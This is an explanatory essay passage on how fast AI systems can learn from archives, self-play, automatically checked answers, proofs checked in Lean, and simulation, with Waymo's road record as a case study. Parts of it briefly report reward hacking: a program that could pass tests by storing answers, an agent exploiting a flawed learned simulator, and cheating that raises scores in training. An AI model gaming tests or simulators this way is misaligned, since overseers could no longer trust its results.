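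Sotala sees no reason why human learners should be close to the best possible. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and slow nerve signals all limit human brains but not computers. Even a perfect learner, though, needs some minimum amount of information. Picking out one of a million equally likely explanations takes about 20 yes-or-no questions if each question rules out half of the explanations that remain, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Someone who asks about the explanations one at a time needs about half a million questions on average. A learner working from recorded data may need far more than the minimum, because somebody else has already chosen the questions.

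### What watching cannot settle

Some questions have no answer in a record of passive observation, however long the record is. Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1, equally often, and that they always agree. Either X causes Y, or a hidden cause sets both. The chances of each observation are:

| Observation | If X causes Y | If a hidden cause sets both |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, and seeing both at 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
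| Watching, and seeing both at 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Setting X to 1, and seeing Y at 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Setting X to 1 seven times, and seeing Y at 1 each time | 1 | 1/128 |

Observations of X and Y have the same probabilities whether X causes Y or a hidden cause causes both, so even a trillion of them leave the odds unchanged. Setting X to 1 breaks its link to the hidden cause. Y will then always be 1 if X causes it, and 1 half the time if it doesn't. A single trial in which Y is 0 therefore rules out X causing Y, while each trial in which Y is 1 doubles the odds in favour of it. Seven 1s in a row raise even odds to 128 to 1, a probability of more than 99 percent.

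The seven trials can run side by side, but faster thinking can't shorten any of them. Setting X by hand can't distinguish a third possibility, that Y causes X, from a hidden cause, because Y would equal 1 half the time in either case. To tell these two apart, the experimenter has to set Y.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the chance that Y is 1 when X happens to be 1, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the chance that Y is 1 when somebody sets X to 1. In the example, the first is 1 under both explanations, while the second is 1 if X causes Y and 1/2 if a hidden cause sets both. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that, for almost all systems of causes, observations alone do not determine the effects of intervening. This result is called the causal hierarchy theorem.

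The theorem applies to a learner with no other knowledge of the system, but scientists usually have some. For example, if they know that X always happens before Y, they can rule out Y causing X. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can also reveal some of the causal directions if certain assumptions hold. Suppose that rain and a neighbour's sprinkler are unrelated over the whole year, but on days when the grass is wet, the sprinkler is less likely to have run if it rained. We would expect this if both wet the grass. So a more intelligent learner would learn more about causes from the same data, up to a point.

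A model can predict data accurately without having found the causes behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model trained on planetary orbits that predicted the planets' paths very well. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point, to see what law it would infer. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Such a model might forecast undisturbed orbits well and still be no help in predicting how a rocket engine would change one.

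### Other people's experiments

Many archives contain the results of interventions, such as clinical trials and bug fixes, as well as passive observations. Some useful interventions were never meant as experiments. In London in 1854, two water companies served many of the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found that houses supplied by the other company had about eight times the rate of cholera deaths. An AI that finds such a case in the records doesn't have to repeat it, but it needs to know that somebody made a change and why, and records often leave this out.

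An AI can also learn how to experiment from recorded data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents trained only to imitate an expert who was testing what causes what. In new situations, these agents ran suitable experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Written explanations helped them generalise. So an AI that has only read about science may already know how to experiment well, though it would still have to run the experiments.

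Choosing experiments well is a separate skill, and current models vary in it. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) altered formulas from 23 papers published between April and September 2026, so that remembering the real ones would not help. AI models then had to find the altered formulas, either from four preset observations or by running simulated experiments of their own choice. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, succeeded in 9.7 percent of attempts with the preset observations and in 16.7 percent when it chose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell from 8.3 percent to 1.4 percent. Each figure comes from 72 attempts, so Astra's gain is from seven successes to twelve. Models that chose their own experiments also decided how many to run, so the gain may come partly from having more data.

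Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, found a similar split. They tested eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, where a model could place particles and watch them move. The best models passed about half of the worlds and kept failing where something important, such as a kind of particle, was hidden. Open-source models did about as well with randomly chosen experiments as with their own, which suggests they chose badly. This weakness may not last. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that leading models' success in five simulated worlds rose sharply over six months, though unevenly across subjects.

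### Who had already done the waiting?

The most impressive results from archived data depend on decades of earlier work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes, opened in 1971 with seven. It held about 170,000 by the time Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Training took about eleven days. In a 2020 contest using shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

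AlphaFold 2 also draws on a much older record, the mutations that have accumulated in related proteins across species over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody could have produced that record in a laboratory. If two positions in a protein's chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. The archive's gaps also limit AlphaFold 2. Most entries show a protein in a single fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 is much less reliable at predicting how proteins move or how a single mutation affects their stability.

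Hurricane forecasting is similar. Traditional models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that DeepMind's cyclone model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of close to 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

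The model has also done well on new storms, which is a stronger test than fitting old ones. In preliminary figures for 13 storms from Jacobs (2025), *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes a similar result for Hurricane Isaias, which formed in October 2026. Conventional models at first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

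The archive saves time because it already contains the outcomes. A three-day forecast made today can't be checked for three days, but a model in training can make the same forecast for a day in 1995 and check it at once. Collecting those outcomes took decades of measurements from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. Physics-based models also built the baseline on which the AI models trained, as Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told the news agency AFP in the article that The Straits Times carried. The AI models still need live data, because each new forecast starts from fresh measurements of the atmosphere.

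No one can enlarge the archive quickly, either. The world has roughly 80 to 90 tropical cyclones a year, so doubling a record of 5,000 storms would take more than half a century.

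## How fast can an AI learn where a computer can check every answer?

An AI can practise far faster than any person in subjects where a computer can produce new examples and check the results, such as chess, mathematical proof and much of programming. A computer can produce a new game of chess in a few seconds and tell from the rules who won, whereas nobody can produce more hurricanes to learn from.

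### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, meaning that it practised only against itself. Its engineers gave it the rules but no human games. Training repeated one cycle:

1. A neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start these outputs are random.
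2. Before each move, a search program explores about 800 continuations. It uses the rules to work out each new position and the network to decide which continuations to follow. The moves that the search tries most often are usually better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
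5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the result of the game, v is the forecast, π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. If the network forecast 0.2 and went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Raising the forecast to 0.6 cuts it to 0.16. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's preferences. Because the opponent improves at the same rate, the games stay close and their results stay informative, unlike those of a robot that keeps repeating a grasp it has already mastered.

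DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its full nine-hour training run. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours, or roughly 20 million games. A person who spends an hour on each game would finish nine in nine hours, so AlphaZero played about 4.9 million times faster. It played about 800,000 times faster than someone playing ten-minute games.

Most of this speed came from playing many games at once. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Each chip finished a game about every four seconds, roughly 1,000 times faster than a person who takes an hour, and running 5,000 chips at once multiplied that speed by 5,000. But the 700,000 updates to the network had to happen one after another, and each took about 46 milliseconds. If every update had needed a day's wait, training would have taken more than 1,900 years, however many chips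 DeepMind had used.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five in which players see only part of the map. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the system played 180 years of games against itself every day. That is about 66,000 times as much as a person who never stops playing, and about 200,000 times as much as a professional who practises eight hours a day. The speed-up came entirely from playing many games in parallel. OpenAI ran each game at roughly half normal speed, because more than twice as many would then fit on the same machines.

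In April 2019, after ten months of training and about 45,000 years of play, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions. A human professional might have played for 20,000 hours, or a little over two years without a break. On that estimate, OpenAI Five needed about 20,000 times as much practice as a person and got through it about 54,000 times as fast, so the extra practice cancelled most of its advantage in speed.

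### Marking answers automatically

Language models can learn from similar automatic scores, called verifiable rewards. This works because, as Transformer observes, checking an answer to a math or coding problem is easier than coming up with one.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and a program finds that four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes each right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (its score minus the average), and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get no right answers in about 85 percent of batches of 16. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not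 always.

The gains can be large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way without first giving it worked solutions to learn from. Its first-try score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 percent to about 71 percent.

For code, the usual score is whether a program passes a set of tests. Tests are less reliable than the rules of chess because they cover only the cases that somebody chose. A program meant to add two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but it could pass a hundred tests by storing a hundred answers. Training would reinforce that program as readily as a correct one. Writing good tasks and checks also takes skilled people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise holds this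 work back. So even if each trial takes seconds, preparing the tasks and checks may take much longer.

A proof avoids the problem of untested cases. A computer could add a million pairs of even numbers and find an even total each time, but that wouldn't rule out an exception among larger pairs. To prove there are no exceptions, we can write the two numbers as 2j and 2k. Their sum is 2(j + k), which is even whatever whole numbers j and k are. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write such arguments in full. A small program at its centre, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

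DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to check its proofs during training. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes how DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning. When AlphaProof worked on a hard problem, it also generated millions of similar ones and learned from those. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate DeepMind system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they reached a silver-medal score. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told the newspaper that the method is slow because AlphaProof has to prove any known theorem missing from Lean's library before using it.

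Lean's reliability has limits too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what the kernel does not settle. A file can assume an extra axiom instead of proving it, contain a placeholder called "sorry" that lets an unfinished step through, or hand part of the checking to other software. The statement in Lean may also differ from the conjecture its author meant to prove. Software can find added axioms and placeholders, but a person has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

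### The proofs of November 2026

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions, and they solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By the end of November, AI had settled three of the best-known open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's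 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied steps that he had not yet mastered.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis filled about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human referee could read in a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct a day after its release. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. One checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three, according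 to HeadTopics. Converting the original files into a form that Lean could use took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026).

Shortening the proof was also quick. Jay reports that volunteers could cut only about 8 percent of the proof by deleting unused code. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic instead rewrote the whole argument with Claude's help, and by 25 November they had cut it to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version a day later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The rewriting was safe because Lean would have rejected any version with a broken step.

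VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from 1979 about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut gives the determinant in under a thousand multiplications, but mathematicians had never found a comparable one for the permanent. The proofs show that none exists for ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

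Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on 23 November. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's 70-page proof, which has a Lean version. Three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic published the proof without waiting for a human mathematician to check it. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

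Multiplying two matrices (n-by-n grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. On 6 October OpenAI released a method whose work grows as n^(9/4), so doubling n means about 4.8 times the work. Its model then started looking for a proof that no method could do better, according to a post quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026). OpenAI released the result on 24 November in a paper that is 111 pages long, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

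iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument. It turns to a different task, checking that no item appears twice in any of several lists. If a better method of multiplying matrices existed, it would allow circuits for this task that are smaller than they can possibly be. The Lean version covers methods that don't use division, while the paper covers division as well.

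The proof also contained an important result that OpenAI had not announced, a new lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to detect duplicates. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Lean can check whether a theorem is true, but not whether it is important.

All three results have proofs in Lean, but the models didn't necessarily learn their mathematics from Lean. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's gold-medal olympiad model of 2025 came from general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and Willison notes that it used no tools. OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems earlier in 2026. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics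 Problems*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for another model. People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model translated them into Lean only after that. A reliable checker is useful even then, because later work can build on a result as soon as it passes.

People need much longer to understand the results. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and only some came with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent most of the following weeks studying one, a proof of a conjecture she had worked on since about 2009.

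### Where does the skill come from?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out learning of this kind. Let W be something in the outside world, X some data about it, and Y anything computed from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in another room, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports how it landed. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A program could analyse it for a century, and its output would still carry no more than 0.53 bits. Only new evidence, such as a second witness, could add to that.

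AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and a training program, both short, yet it ended up with megabytes of network settings that let it play better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to show that the standard measures of information leave something out, because they assume a learner has unlimited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so such a learner could work them all out and would gain nothing from practice.

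Real learners have limited time, so they can't use a consequence until someone has worked it out. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. Telling the factors to someone who knows the number adds no information in the standard sense, but it saves the work of finding them. Self-play does that kind of work in advance and stores the results in a form the network can use quickly.

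Finzi and colleagues define a measure that takes the time limit into account. Among all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T, take the program P with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data. Epiplexity is |P| for the best program, and it measures the structure a learner can find in the time allowed. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data exactly, and it measures whatever still looks random. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any other. An endlessly repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little apparent randomness.

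They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, because there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing, and the measured epiplexity was high. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down, and all three ran for the same number of steps. Computation can therefore produce a great deal worth learning from very little, but only if the process is suitable.

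Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, but Finzi and colleagues say that this structure is not guaranteed to help with another task. The data processing inequality also still holds, so AlphaZero could not have learned which openings people enjoy, even from a trillion games against itself, because the rules of chess contain no information about that.

### Where the rules stop

A feedback loop needs no contact with the outside world if a program contains both the rules that determine the result of every action and the test of success, and if the question is only about what follows from those rules. Chess meets these conditions, and so does proving a given statement from given axioms.

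Small changes to the question can break these conditions. Dota 2 met them only until its maker, Valve, changed the game, and OpenAI then had to adapt its partly trained system. Rules can settle whether a program meets a precise written specification, but not whether the specification describes what customers want. The exponent 9/4 comes from counting operations, but how long a real chip takes also depends on how it moves data. iXBT notes that the new result won't make practical computing faster.

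Where the conditions hold, the argument that an AI must wait for the world fails, because knowledge there doesn't have to come from observation. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years because mathematicians lacked the right argument, and finding it eventually took more thinking rather than an experiment. Kevin Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, therefore doesn't apply to mathematics. His own examples, such as the ageing of cells, fail the first condition, because nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell.

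## How well does simulated experience carry over to the world?

Nobody has the complete rules for a robot's hand or a busy street, but engineers can write approximate ones and let an AI practise on those in simulation. The AI can then practise as fast as the computers allow, much as it can in chess. Because the simulator's rules are approximate, unlike the chess rules AlphaZero trained on, a skill learned in simulation tends to work less well in the world. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap.

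### How a simulator goes wrong

Some errors come from numbers that nobody has measured. To hold an object of weight W between two fingertips, each finger has to press with a force of at least

W ÷ (2μ),

where μ is the amount of friction between finger and object. An object of about 200 grams weighs 2 newtons, so each finger must press with 1.25 newtons if μ is 0.8 and with 2 newtons if μ is 0.5. In a simulator that sets μ at 0.8, a controller could learn to press with 1.3 newtons. It would never fail in simulation, but if the real μ were 0.5, it would drop the object every time.

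Other errors come from effects that the simulator leaves out or represents badly. *AGILE* (2026), a paper on a system for training humanoid robots, names errors in modelling motors and contact between surfaces as main causes of failure during development. Some controllers also learned movements that real motors could not follow.

Small errors add up over many steps. If each step of a simulation stays faithful to the world with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, a sequence of n steps stays faithful with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37 percent for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A 90 percent chance of getting through 100 steps would require each step to be about 99.9 percent reliable.

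This formula overstates the problem for robots because it treats every error as permanent. A robot with a camera can see that an object has slipped and tighten its grip. The simulation itself can't correct its errors this way, because it bases each prediction on the previous one. Engineers can limit the resulting errors by keeping simulated runs short, as in *DexWAC* (2026), a method for training robot hands that starts every run from a real observation.

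A learner can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained an agent inside the imitation. When the imitation had very little randomness, the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of 2,100 in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and the agent's average fell to 918 steps in the imitation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

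Inside a simulation, such cheating simply earns a model a higher score, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor write about their own training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The problem gets worse as a learner tries more strategies, just as a search through more theories turns up more wrong ones that happen to fit old data.

A self-improving system also needs the simulator to rank its versions correctly, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee that. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two humanoid-robot controllers, one trained on 100 real demonstrations and the other on 100 simulated ones. The controller trained on real demonstrations succeeded 31 percent of the time in simulation and 40 percent in reality, while the one trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded 39 percent of the time in simulation and 35 percent in reality. The simulated results were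 within nine points of the real ones, but they reversed the controllers' order. The five-point gap between the real results could be chance, but a system that improves by many small steps has to choose between versions about that close.

### Varying the simulator and fitting it

One remedy, called domain randomisation, is to train on many slightly different simulators. For each practice run, the computer picks uncertain quantities, such as friction, weight and motor strength, from a range of values. The controller is then trained to maximise its average score across that range. In the fingertip example, a controller trained with μ anywhere from 0.4 to 1 would learn to press with at least 2.5 newtons, which is enough for any surface in the range. But it would press harder than most objects need, which could bruise a strawberry, and it would still drop an object whose μ was 0.3.

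In a classic example from 2018, OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The controller got about 100 years of simulated practice in some 50 hours, and no practice on the real hand. In ten trials on the real hand, it reached a median of 13 positions in a row. A controller trained without random variation in the simulation did well in simulation after about three simulated years, but its median on the real hand was zero.

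In 2019 OpenAI used the same hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A standard program chose which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them. The hand finished 60 percent of attempts that needed 15 turns, but only 20 percent of the hardest, which needed 26.

For the cube, OpenAI set the ranges automatically. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this method starts from values measured in the real world and tests the controller at the edges of each range. It widens a range when the controller succeeds there and narrows it when the controller fails. However, the method varies only the quantities somebody chose to include. The review adds that changing how objects look cannot correct errors in how they move.

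Simulation alone can now produce useful skills in less controlled settings. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learned to open doors in a simulator with varied colours, textures and lighting. On real doors, it succeeded about as often as an expert controlling it remotely, and 28 percent more often than non-experts. Even experts find it awkward to control a whole humanoid body remotely, so matching them is a lower standard than it sounds.

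Engineers can also fit the simulator to measurements. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how to do this for a robot hand. The engineers command the same movement for the same length of time on the real hand and the simulated one. They then adjust the control settings and force limits of each simulated joint to make the difference between the results as small as possible. Fitting works for the hand because its joints stay the same from one task to the next. The objects change, so the engineers randomly vary the objects' friction, size and weight.

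Fitting a simulator to a real robot can take very little real data. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich used simulation to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its motors were hard to describe with equations, so they modeled them with a neural network trained on less than four minutes of recordings from the real joints. Training a walking controller in the simulator then took about four hours on a desktop computer, and ANYmal moved 25 percent faster than its previous record.

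### Learned simulators and real practice

Cloth, food and traffic are harder to describe than motors, so engineers increasingly replace the whole simulator with a neural network called a world model. Given recent camera images and a proposed action, it predicts what the cameras would see next. A world model can learn effects that nobody knows how to write as equations, but it is reliable only in situations similar to its training data.

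*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports large gains from this kind of practice. Robots first learned four tasks by imitating 40 to 200 demonstrations of each. At a minute each, 200 demonstrations would take a little over three hours. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model then raised average success on real robots from 43 to 75 percent. The gains were uneven. Success rose from 33 to 83 percent on a task with a cup, but reached only 49 percent on one that involved pushing a T-shaped block.

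The quality of the world model matters a great deal. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows that some world models predict success when a grasp has failed. If the trend in its results holds, an ordinary world model would predict success about 9 percent of the time for a controller that always fails. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, using the same starting controller and the same amount of real practice for each. The more accurate one improved the controller on all four real tasks, while the other brought no gain or a decline on two. The final success rates differed by 12 to 24 percentage points, which is only three to six successes in 25 trials. A difference of three on one task could easily be luck, but luck is less likely to explain why the same world model did better on all four.

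A final stage of real practice corrects some of what simulation got wrong. In 2019 Google researchers trained robot arms to pick up unfamiliar objects. After training only in simulation, the arms succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. Practicing with 5,000 attempts on real arms raised this to 91 percent. An earlier Google system had needed 580,000 real attempts, or about 800 hours of robot time, to reach a similar level, so simulation replaced 99 percent of the real practice. At the earlier system's pace, 5,000 attempts would take one robot about seven hours.

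Recent systems mix simulated and real practice throughout training. *WorldSample* (2026) builds on a method in which a robot practises on real objects and a person steps in to correct it. It adds practice in a world model that is continually updated with new real data. Average success on five tasks rose from 56 to 82 percent. On two of the tasks, the robot reached 95 percent success with half as much real practice on one and a third less on the other. Reducing real practice also saves labour, because each real attempt needs a manual reset (*Rollback*, 2026).

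### Two decades of learning to drive

Developers of self-driving cars have tested this combination for longer and at greater risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. This loop has taken more than two decades for cars, whereas AlphaZero's took a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the cars' slower progress to safety, which limits how much larger each round can be than the one before.

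Suppose a company drives 1,000 miles in its first round and has to work up to a billion. It needs six more rounds if it can safely drive ten times as far in each new round, and 20 if it can only double the distance.

Rare accidents are a good reason for such caution. By the figures of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no such crash in n million miles would be

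e^(−0.21n).

If self-driving cars had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, their chance of avoiding one would fall to 5 percent at about 14 million miles. A company therefore needs roughly that much driving without a serious crash to be fairly confident that its cars are no worse than people. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 4,500 cars would cover the distance in about three weeks, while 100 cars would take almost three years. But a responsible company can't put 4,500 cars on the road until a smaller fleet has shown that they are safe.

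Better sample efficiency would not remove this wait. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but that is too little driving to show how often anyone will cause a serious crash. Safety probably doesn't fully explain the two decades, though. Computer vision was much weaker when the work began, and waiting for permission to drive further can't delay a company until it has a working car.

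By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group, calculated a similar reduction of 81 percent for an earlier period covering about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Bryan Reimer of MIT warns that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from past miles are an imperfect guide to today's cars (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

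By February 2026, the cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, according to Waymo (2026). The company had also built a world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo's model can generate scenes the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, and can simulate how a recorded drive might have gone if the car had made a different decision. The crash figures can't separate the contribution of simulation from that of road driving, because the same software was developed using both.

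### What the road revealed

One of the scenes Waymo generated in February showed a flooded suburban street. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to real flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. A realistic simulated flood can prevent that wrong response only if the simulator also scores driving into deep water as a failure.

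Freeways caused more trouble. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. At the time, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity could be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), so the company had anticipated the kind of problem that followed.

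In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

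The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. At the end of November it still had no final fix. Waymo had taken about six weeks after the May incidents to write and install the first fix, and several more months to find out that it was inadequate.

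Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA is investigating whether the software fix failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

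### Why people are harder to simulate

The article also describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. A good simulation of that junction has to represent what the officer expects the car to do and how other drivers interpret the officer's signals, as well as the officer's uniform and gestures.

Engineers can describe a motor with a few numbers that stay the same from day to day, but they can't describe people this way, because people differ from one another, their reasons are hidden, and they change their behaviour once they get used to a machine. For example, a driver who learns that robotaxis always give way may start cutting in front of them. A recording made before robotaxis arrived can't show that reaction.

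Software companies face the same problem even without robots. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to reproduce the computer a coding model works on than the person who directs the model. Companies often use a language model to play that person, but recent studies show that it does so poorly.

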